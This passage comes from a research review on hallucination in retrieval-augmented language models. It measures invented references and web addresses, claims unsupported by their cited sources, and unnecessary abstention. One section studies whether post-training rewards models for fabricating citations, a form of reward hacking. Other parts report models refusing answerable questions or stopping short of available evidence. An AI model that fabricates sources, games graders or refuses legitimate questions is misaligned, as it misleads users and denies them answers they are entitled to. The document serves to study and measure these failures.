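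Some recent models lost little accuracy when the fact contradicted general knowledge. The accuracy of GLM-5.2, an openly available model, fell from 79% to 72%, and the share of its replies with both the right answer and the right lines fell from 73% to 70%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also kept high accuracy, but less often gave the right lines along with the right answer. GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models declined more sharply. A test that scored only the answers would have missed much of the decline. However, the planted facts concerned what fictional characters can eat, and models may find a conflict over a dose or an effect size harder to handle.

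Researchers disagree about whether the search or the generator causes more errors. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) attributes more to the generator. On medical questions, models overrode retrieved evidence about four times as often as the search failed to supply it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, they did so about seven times as often. Banerjee and colleagues attribute more errors to the search, perhaps partly because their questions needed facts from as many as four articles. The balance probably depends on the questions, so a developer would have to measure both kinds of failure on the questions the system receives.

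A generator can also follow the passages too closely. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a system instructed to answer only from the passages. When the researchers tampered with the passages, the model had only the false text to use, even where it could have answered correctly without it. Such an instruction helps when a passage is more up to date than the model's training data, but does harm when the passage is wrong.

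### Irrelevant passages and long inputs

A retrieved passage can be on the right topic and still mislead the generator. A search for neonicotinoids and foraging might return a study of mite treatments in beehives, and the generator might attribute the drop in foraging reported there to neonicotinoids.

Passages on a completely different topic may be less likely to cause false answers. When *In RAG We Trust?* gave its model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without passages, and therefore under a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% correctly. Joren and colleagues also told their models to use only the search results, yet got many false answers. One likely reason is that their passages often mentioned the person or thing in the question, although the models also differed.

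*RE-SciVQA* (2026) tested whether retrieved text distracts models answering questions about scientific figures. Adding retrieved text lowered the score of a model without special training. After training with such text, the model used it better, but it still did slightly worse on unanswerable questions with the text than without it, apparently because it tried to find an answer in the text. Retrieved text made no difference on yes-or-no questions that didn't depend on the image.

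Giving the generator more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but the extra text can also make its answer worse. Asai and colleagues tested this by giving their generators between 5 and 25 passages for each of 100 computer science questions. Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five. Beyond ten, its correctness and citations got worse, and its citation F1 fell to about 10. The version they had trained on scientific material still performed well with up to 20 passages. Its citation F1 stayed around 40, as did that of the larger Llama 3.1 70B, though both models declined somewhat.

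The untrained model's input was far below the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 accepts, since twenty-five passages of 250 words come to 6,250 words, or perhaps 9,000 tokens. A model's maximum input length is therefore a poor guide to how much it can use well. The test can't show whether length itself hurt performance, because each added passage also ranked lower for relevance than those before it.

Newer models handle much longer inputs. Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts among unrelated sentences in texts of up to a million characters, roughly the length of 20 papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on texts of up to 700,000 characters. The questions were easy because the surrounding sentences had little in common with the hidden facts.

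Models still made errors on a harder version, in which the question and the evidence shared few words. Asking the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to cite the supporting lines raised their accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, so they must have been missing answers they were able to find. When the evidence was in two places, GPT-5 cited one place 95.1% of the time and the other 98.6%, while Sonnet 4.5 cited them 64.6% and 21.4% of the time. The strongest models can now search a very long text reliably, but others often find part of the evidence and miss the rest.

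Long inputs may work better than retrieved passages when the question concerns a few known papers. Banerjee and colleagues tested five models on questions about 11 papers on language processing. Each question identified a particular paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. All five models scored higher with the full text of the 11 papers than with the three best passages. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.697 with the full papers and at most 0.566 with passages. Passages did worse partly because a passage cut from the middle of a paper doesn't show who wrote it. The comparison covered only 38 answerable questions, and no model can take in a collection of 45 million papers this way.

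### Disagreement and overgeneralisation

The ecologist's passages might include one field study in which exposed bees made fewer trips and another in which they didn't. A good answer would report both and look for the reason they differ. A generator may instead report only one, or blend them into a "moderate" effect that neither found.

By Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory passages are usually insufficient. Passages with several possible answers are sufficient if they also show which answer applies in which case. In their example, the question is what sport Mia plays, and the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. For the bee studies, the distinguishing detail might be the dose, and a generator that has it can explain the conflict. If the dose is in a part of the paper that the search didn't return, the conflict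 will look irreconcilable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-based RAG systems, lists conflicting documents as one reason hallucination persists despite retrieval, but doesn't measure their effect. Some developers have several agents debate the conflict before one of them writes the answer.

Overgeneralisation is easier to miss because the summary closely resembles its source. For example, a paper may report that caged bumblebees fed a high dose of imidacloprid made fewer trips, and the answer may cite it as showing that neonicotinoids reduce foraging in bees. The answer omits the dose and the caging, and it extends the finding from bumblebees to bees and from one insecticide to its whole class. A grader may well mark the citation as partial support.

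Even short summaries often add something that the source doesn't contain. RAGTruth is a collection of model outputs in which annotators marked content that the supplied text did not support. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that the annotators found such content in 46% of the news summaries by Llama 2 7B and 22% of those by Llama 3 8B. Both models are small and old. The figures cover every kind of unsupported content, so they are only an upper limit on how many of these summaries overgeneralise.

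Staying closer to the source's wording may reduce hallucination. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compared six models on 839 RAGTruth questions and found that the models that copied more from the passages hallucinated less. With only six models, this is a loose correlation, but it is plausible because a copied sentence keeps any qualifications it contains. It can still mislead if the qualification was in the sentence before it.

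### Measuring copying and recall inside the model

If attention brings in information from the passages and feed-forward networks supply stored knowledge, measuring both inside the model might show when it is about to hallucinate. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on three Llama models, using questions for which the supplied text was accurate and relevant.

They calculated two scores for each token of an answer. The external context score, E, estimates how much the model used the passages. To calculate it, they took the 10% of passage tokens to which an attention head gave the most weight, averaged their vectors, and computed the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's vector. The parametric knowledge score, P, estimates how much the model used stored knowledge. To calculate it, they converted the model's internal vector into next-token probabilities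 before and after a feed-forward network acted on it, and measured the size of the change.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average E in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. P was higher in hallucinated answers, especially in the later layers. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the heads that tend to copy text and, separately, amplified the feed-forward networks linked to hallucination. Each change reduced the likelihood of truthful answers more than the same change elsewhere in the network, which is better evidence of cause than the correlations alone.

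ReDeEP combines the scores into a prediction:

H = α ΣP − β ΣE

The sums run over the networks and heads most closely linked to hallucination, α and β are positive weights, and a high H predicts hallucination. The usual measure of such a detector is AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On RAGTruth, the two versions of ReDeEP reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.75 for Llama 2 7B.

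Dubanowska and colleagues showed that most of this performance may have nothing to do with copying or recall. RAGTruth combines question answering and news summaries with a task in which the model turns structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its outputs on the data task, far more than on the others. Labeling every output from that task as hallucinated and every other output as truthful gives an AUC of 0.71. When the tasks were evaluated separately, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the data task, where guessing would score 0.50. When its settings were tuned on RAGTruth and applied to another dataset, it scored 0.50 for Llama 3 8B.

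*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also linked hallucination to later feed-forward networks, this time in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6b. A detector trained on that model's signals also worked on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. This could be useful because developers can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity. But Qwen's activity while processing another model's text can't show where GPT-4.1-mini got a sentence. The signal may reflect a mismatch between the answer and the passages, whatever caused the mismatch.

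Dassen and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern for citations. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents and measured activity as each model produced a citation number. The feed-forward networks changed the vector more before correct citations than before incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that stored knowledge may help the model confirm what it finds in the passages. These results don't directly contradict ReDeEP's, because Dassen and colleagues studied a different token and measured the size of the change to the vector rather than its effect on word probabilities. But the results count against the idea that less recall always makes an answer more reliable.

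*LUMINA* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the earlier studies showed their scores correlate with hallucination but didn't check whether the scores measure the use of passages or stored knowledge. Sun, Tan, Dassen and their colleagues also tested only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Their work makes it plausible that poor coordination between copying and recall causes some hallucinations, but it doesn't yet let anyone trace a particular sentence to its source.

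### The cost of abstaining

The simplest defence against insufficient passages is to make the system abstain whenever it has them. This prevents false answers, but it also discards the correct answers that a model would have given from its training or from partial evidence. The results that Joren and colleagues report for their 115 hand-labelled questions make it possible to work out the exchange, assuming that the system recognises insufficient passages perfectly:

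| Model | Correct, no rule | False, no rule | Correct, with rule | False, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 30 | 53 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 21 | 54 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 16 | 52 | 8 |

For Gemini, the rule is well worth using because it removes 21 false answers and only five correct ones. For GPT-4o, it removes eight false answers and 12 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That ratio corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60% in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. A scientist checking a drug dose would probably want a much higher threshold, while one looking for ideas might accept a lower one.

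A real system would sometimes misjudge sufficiency. The best automatic judge that Joren and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the human labels 93% of the time. They recommend a more flexible rule that combines a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, so that the model abstains when the predicted risk of hallucination passes a chosen level. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%.

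Training a model to abstain proved harder. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 400 of which had insufficient passages and "I don't know" as the answer. On questions that required several facts, the model then abstained less often than before, with abstentions falling from 11.8% to 2.2%. Its correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23%, and its false answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training was unstable, so another attempt might do better, but adding "I don't know" to the examples isn't enough.

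A system can also abstain too often. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, tested a basic set-up that gave a model five abstracts and one chance to answer. The model finished without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. The answers it gave were slightly more accurate than its answers without retrieval, but it gave so few that it got fewer questions right overall. When a fact was missing from the five abstracts, the model stopped, although it could have searched again or used what it already knew.

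Better input can reduce these unnecessary refusals without making the model more willing to guess. In Banerjee and colleagues' test with 11 language-processing papers, models refused to answer 24–40% of the answerable questions when working from passages, but only 13–18% when given the full papers.

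## References that do not exist

A language model that cannot search must produce references from its training alone. Asai and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models under this condition. Each model answered questions in computer science and biomedicine and listed the papers it cited, and the researchers checked whether papers with those titles existed. OpenScholar answered using its search.

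| System | Invented, computer science | Invented, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0% | 0% |

In the preprint's tests, GPT-4o cited about five papers per biomedical answer, and about 95% of them didn't exist. The preprint's abstract and Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release for the published version, both say that GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations, a range that is too low for the biomedical answers.

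OpenScholar's zero follows from its design. Its citations are numbers that point to retrieved passages, so the generator never has to remember a title.

This works only if something enforces the link between citations and passages. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models had to choose about ten references from a supplied list. In the first round, up to 1.2% of a model's citations matched nothing on the list. The researchers could remove these automatically, because checking a citation against a short list is easy.

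### Newer models citing from memory

Many models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, invent fewer references, but their rates vary widely. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and searched for the titles in academic databases and on the web. Of 331,809 usable references, 50.3% matched no real paper. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, at 14.2%, and Hunyuan-A13B the highest, at 94.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 21.8% and GPT-5 50.9%. A search option, switched on in half of the test conditions, made little difference on average.

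The matching seems sound, since a manual check of 400 references the software had flagged as invented found only eight mistakes. The prompt is a bigger concern because it required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade apologies. A model that could name only six suitable papers had to invent the rest or break the instructions. The results show how models behave when they can't abstain, and a scientist who asks for "a few key papers" may see fewer invented references.

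The rate also depended on the subject, from 28.8% in language processing to 80.2% in digital libraries. It rose with the stated year of publication, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Recent papers are rare or absent in the training data, so one would expect this rise from a model working from memory. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request, real titles recurred much more often than invented ones, which suggests that repeating a request could help expose invented references.

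Models released as late as May 2026 still had difficulty with biomedical references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models to supply it without search. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself invented, so there may be no real paper that fits some of them.

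Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, invented 13.0%, so Opus 4.8 does better only if refusals are counted in the denominator. Most of the other models never declined.

Still newer models do far better in a different field. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the citations they gave from memory. This rate isn't comparable to the scientific figures, because a country's statutes form a small collection that lawyers cite over and over, whereas there are tens of millions of scientific papers, most of which few people ever cite. The same models could have a much higher rate on obscure papers.

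### Why a model supplies references it doesn't have

Ignorance alone doesn't explain why models invent references, since a model that doesn't know a reference could leave it out. Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training encourages models to invent one instead, in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The experiments used 900 questions on law, medicine and (mostly computational) science, and openly available models saved at different stages of training.

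Post-trained models invented citations at a rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for the base models they came from. Asking for citations in the prompt raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

One possible cause is that the people or models grading answers during training give higher scores to those that look well sourced, without checking whether the sources exist. To test this, Naboulsi trained a scoring model only on superficial features of citations. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they had more citations. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring rewards guesses. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model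 that more readily provides citations when asked will have more opportunities to invent them. Naboulsi considers the reward explanation possible but unproven. Settling the question would require training models with different rewards and comparing the results.

### How invented references return when search is available

Search gives a model real references to copy, but the model may not use them, in the simplest case because it doesn't search. When the models in *NitiBench+* had a search tool, the 13 commercial ones invented almost no citations. Qwen3-8B, which was among the models that rarely or never called the tool, still invented 19.2% of its citations.

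This may also explain a puzzling result in GhostCite. When search and step-by-step reasoning were both switched on, the average rate of invented references rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues accessed all the models through a third-party service, and they warn that its settings may not provide each company's full search system. The result shows that turning on a search option does not guarantee fewer invented references, but it is poor evidence about how well search works when a model uses it.

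A model can also find fewer references than the user wants. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on four cardiology topics. No tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all of them beyond the eleventh place in a list. Nine of the ten were on one emerging topic, for which the researchers had requested 22 articles.

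Finally, a model may find the right page and still write the reference from memory. If the ecologist's search returns a real article on neonicotinoids, the page's address is in the model's input, but unless the software inserts it, the model has to reproduce it token by token. It may instead write an address that follows the journal's usual pattern and ends in a plausible article number. Unlike a paraphrased sentence, which usually keeps its meaning, an address with one wrong digit can lead to a different paper or to none.

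Systems that take references directly from a database avoid inventing them. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented citations from every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a medical service. The study suggests that OpenEvidence may get its citations from existing search features instead of generating them with its language model, though the company hasn't disclosed how it works.

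### Counting invented web addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured nonexistent references in systems that search the web. They tested search-augmented models, which search and then write a fairly short answer, and deep research systems, which run many searches and write a long cited report.

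The researchers' software tried to open every address. If an address failed to open, the software looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers classified the address as a real page that had since gone offline if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none.

They first examined existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from the DRBench benchmark. The paper reports 53,090 addresses from ten systems, but its counts for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may include systems that the researchers excluded.

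| System | Addresses | Did not open | Apparently invented | Dead page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
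| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the web addresses were apparently invented, and 5% to 18% didn't open. Rao and colleagues excluded three systems from these ranges because all of their addresses appeared to be invented, which suggested that the systems hadn't searched the web at all. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of search, but users of those systems would still have received the addresses.

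When the addresses are pooled, 10.7% of those from the two deep research systems were invented, compared with 4.8% of those from the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many rounds of searching and writing. However, Google's system supplied 73% of the deep research addresses, so the pooled rate mostly reflects that system. OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models.

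Google's results offer a closer comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently invented 4.8% of the addresses it cited with ordinary search and 13.3% in its deep research version. Something about the longer process seems to have made that model less reliable, though OpenAI's system shows that long reports don't always have this effect. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its system to citing pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either product.

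The difference is even larger when counted per report. Google's system gave an average of 113 web addresses per question, of which about 15 were apparently invented. OpenAI's gave 41, of which one or two were apparently invented.

Search engines index some pages that later disappear, so a system that copies addresses from its search results should occasionally cite a dead page. About two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research system were dead pages. The four other OpenAI models had none among roughly 110 failures, which suggests that they made up those addresses.

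### Differences between fields

Rao and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all with search, 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. The models produced 168,021 web addresses, of which 8.2% didn't open. This rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied the most between fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. In medicine, the rate was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini.

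Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the records of what each search tool had returned, not from the text of the answers. An address in such a record normally comes from the search engine, so a failure is more likely to be a dead page than an invention. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how often medical websites move their pages more than how often models invent addresses. The researchers don't report how many of the failed addresses had archived copies.

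### Is 3–13% a lower bound?

The rates of invention that Rao and colleagues report may be too high, although they describe these rates as conservative lower bounds. Their method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine archived it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let N be the share of addresses that don't open and S the share classified as dead pages. If the archive holds a fraction a of real pages that have since died, the true share of dead pages is S/a, and

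true rate of invention = N − S/a

For Google's deep research system, N is 18.5% and S is 5.2%. If the archive held 80% of dead pages, the rate of invention would be 12.0% instead of 13.3%. For OpenAI's deep research system, the rate would fall from 3.5% to about 1.9%, and to almost zero if the archive held only 65%. Incomplete archiving can't plausibly account for Google's rate, which would reach zero only if the archive held about 28% of dead pages. It also can't account for the results of the four OpenAI models with no dead pages. If their 110 failures were really dead pages, an archive that held even half of them should have turned up many.

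Some of the failed addresses may not have been dead. The main count includes failed connections among the pages that don't open, but when the researchers retried 65 such addresses from the expert questions in a real browser, just over half led to a working site.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Many publishers refuse automated visitors, and Rao and colleagues didn't count those refusals as failures. They defend this with another browser check, in which 99.7% of the addresses that had refused automated visitors belonged to working sites. But in most cases the browser met a paywall or another block, so the check confirmed that the publisher's site worked without confirming that the article existed. An invented address could pass this test if it were on ScienceDirect, or on a site that responds to any unknown address with its home page.

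The figures are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low. They strongly support the claim that some search-based systems invented addresses, but are less reliable on the exact rate. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. A developer can remove most broken links by having the model test its addresses before it answers, as Rao and colleagues did with their own tool.

### Real papers with wrong details

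A reference can point to a real paper and still misdescribe it. Topaz and colleagues found that when a model working from memory named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each identified real papers in about 77% of responses, but Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%.

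Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested whether search solves this problem. BibTeX is a format many scientists use to store references, with separate fields for details such as authors, title, year and journal. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for a BibTeX entry for each paper.

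The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. If errors were spread randomly across fields, only about 23% of entries would have had none, so the errors must cluster in certain papers. Most errors were missing information, which accounted for 10.1% of all fields. Another 3.5% of fields were partly correct, only 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% had details from another paper or the wrong version.

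The models did best on papers they had probably seen in training. Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% for the highly cited papers to 41.4% for the recent ones. All three models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search can't explain the drop. Search helped some models more than others. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

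These author scores are lenient because the test checked only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to match lowered accuracy on the author field from about 91% to 80%. Just over a quarter of the additional errors were formatting differences, but many others were missing or wrong co-authors.

To correct the entries, Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a program that retrieves a paper's official record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. They tried two ways of using it. In the single-stage version, GPT-5 or Claude searched the web, called clibib and wrote the entry in one process. This raised the two models' accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right.

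In the two-stage version, the model first wrote an entry as before. The software then fetched the official record, checked that the titles were similar, and asked the model to revise its entry field by field. Across all three models, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of entries without errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that searching and revising are better done separately.

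Their comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The two-stage software looked up each paper by its web address or DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, which it apparently took from the benchmark's own data. In the single-stage version, the model had to find the identifier itself. The researchers also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so a model that copied clibib's record would often match the key even where the record was wrong. A scientist who starts with only a title should expect a smaller improvement.

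## Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can be real, easy to open and accurate in every bibliographic detail, and the source may still not support the claim the answer attributes to it. How this happens depends partly on when the system attaches the citation.

### How a citation gets attached to a sentence

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tests three ways of producing citations in answers to questions about hospital records. The model can cite as it writes, add citations after writing the whole answer, or answer only from a set of citations fixed in advance. Some systems combine these methods, as OpenScholar does with its final citation check. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses several passes of retrieval and citation for medical questions.

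When the generator cites as it writes, the source is in its input, and errors come from the paraphrase. Suppose a passage reports that honeybees exposed to imidacloprid made 20 foraging trips an hour instead of 30, but only at the highest dose. The generator might write that trips fell by 20%, when they fell by a third, or it might leave out the dose.

A system might also merge information from two sources and cite only one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example from a report on the consultancy PwC. The system wrote that PwC's US firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage wasn't in the cited source. It came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the system had read but didn't cite.

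When a system searches for a citation after writing a sentence, it looks for a passage that resembles the sentence. But a passage reporting that imidacloprid did not reduce foraging also resembles the claim that it did. Because the system is looking for support, it can also stop at the one paper that agrees with the sentence and never reach five that disagree.

Both methods can credit a finding to a paper that only mentions it. The introduction to a paper on bee diets might say that imidacloprid reduces foraging and cite the experiment that showed this. That statement may match the ecologist's sentence better than anything in the experiment's own report, so the answer cites the paper on diets. An LLM judge will probably accept the citation because the cited page contains the statement. Most published rates of unsupported claims therefore don't include this error.

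### Working links to relevant pages

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how often the claims in AI-written research reports match their sources. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write cited reports on 130 questions from the DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp benchmarks. A program then split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with the web addresses cited for it.

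Each pair went through three tests. The first checked whether the link returned any content. An LLM judge then assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Links that worked | On topic | Passed fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
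| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
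| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the fact check. A reader who clicked a few links to see whether they looked right would learn very little about whether the claims were supported. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations, so their scores are based on few reports.

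Onweller and colleagues argue that models that cite more are less accurate. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored between 39% and 59%, while Anthropic's scored between 52% and 77%. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of citing more. Newer models also did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

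The main results probably come from fewer than 130 questions per model. Every percentage in the table's first column matches a whole number out of 30. For example, 83.3% is 25 out of 30, but no whole number of reports out of 130 rounds to 83.3%.

### Was the fact check too strict?

The researchers work at PwC, which did not develop any of the models. They don't name the model they used as a judge. They calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it, so readers can't estimate how much its mistakes changed the scores.

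A claim passed if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or the judge was uncertain, so a score of 39% doesn't mean that 61% of the claims were false. *CompareDR* (2026), another evaluation of research reports, has separate labels for claims that are supported, partly supported or contradicted, and for insufficient material. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. The judge also rates separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does, which distinguishes a true claim with a bad citation from a false claim. These distinctions matter to the ecologist, who would delete a contradicted claim but might only need a better source for one the page doesn't mention.

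The way Onweller and colleagues paired sentences with sources could also have lowered the scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, their program applied it to all the earlier uncited sentences in the passage. Writers often use one citation for several sentences, but if the first of those sentences was the model's own comment, the judge would look for it in the source and fail it. The judge also assessed each source separately. If a sentence makes two claims and cites one source for each, both sentence-source pairs might fail, although Liu and colleagues' rules would count both citations as correct.

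The biggest uncertainty is whether the fact-check judge received whole pages. For the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the fact check, but their outline of the procedure uses the same stored page content for both tests, so the same limit may apply.

The first 5,000 characters of a scientific paper usually cover the abstract and part of the introduction. A judge that saw only this text could identify the topic, but a number from the results section would appear to be missing. This would produce the table's pattern of high scores for topic and low scores for facts. If the judge did read whole pages, the low scores are much stronger evidence against the models. Either way, all the models went through the same procedure, so the large gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is probably at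 least partly real.

### More searching and fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. These are the shares of claims that passed the fact check:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
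| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, while both models' scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues attribute the declines to information overload, in which the models confuse facts from different sources as the number of sources grows.

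The paper doesn't give the number of claims behind each score, but the percentages suggest that it was small. With a limit of 10 calls, Claude's scores on the three tests were 92.3%, 92.3% and 74.4%, which match 36, 36 and 29 out of 39. With a limit of 50, its scores match 48, 48 and 30 out of 49. Larger totals could round to the same percentages. But if each score is based on about 40 claims, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and some of Claude's decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to attribute to chance, even if its first score is based on only 14 claims, the smallest number that gives 78.6%. However, results for claims in the same report may be correlated, which would make the scores less certain than these counts suggest.

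Besides information overload, a change in the kinds of claims the model makes could explain the lower score. A model that can make only two calls may write a short report with a few simple facts. With 150 calls it can include more figures and comparisons, which are harder to support, so the score could fall even if the model handled each kind of claim as well as before. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking for the same facts each time and varying only the number of other pages the model reads.

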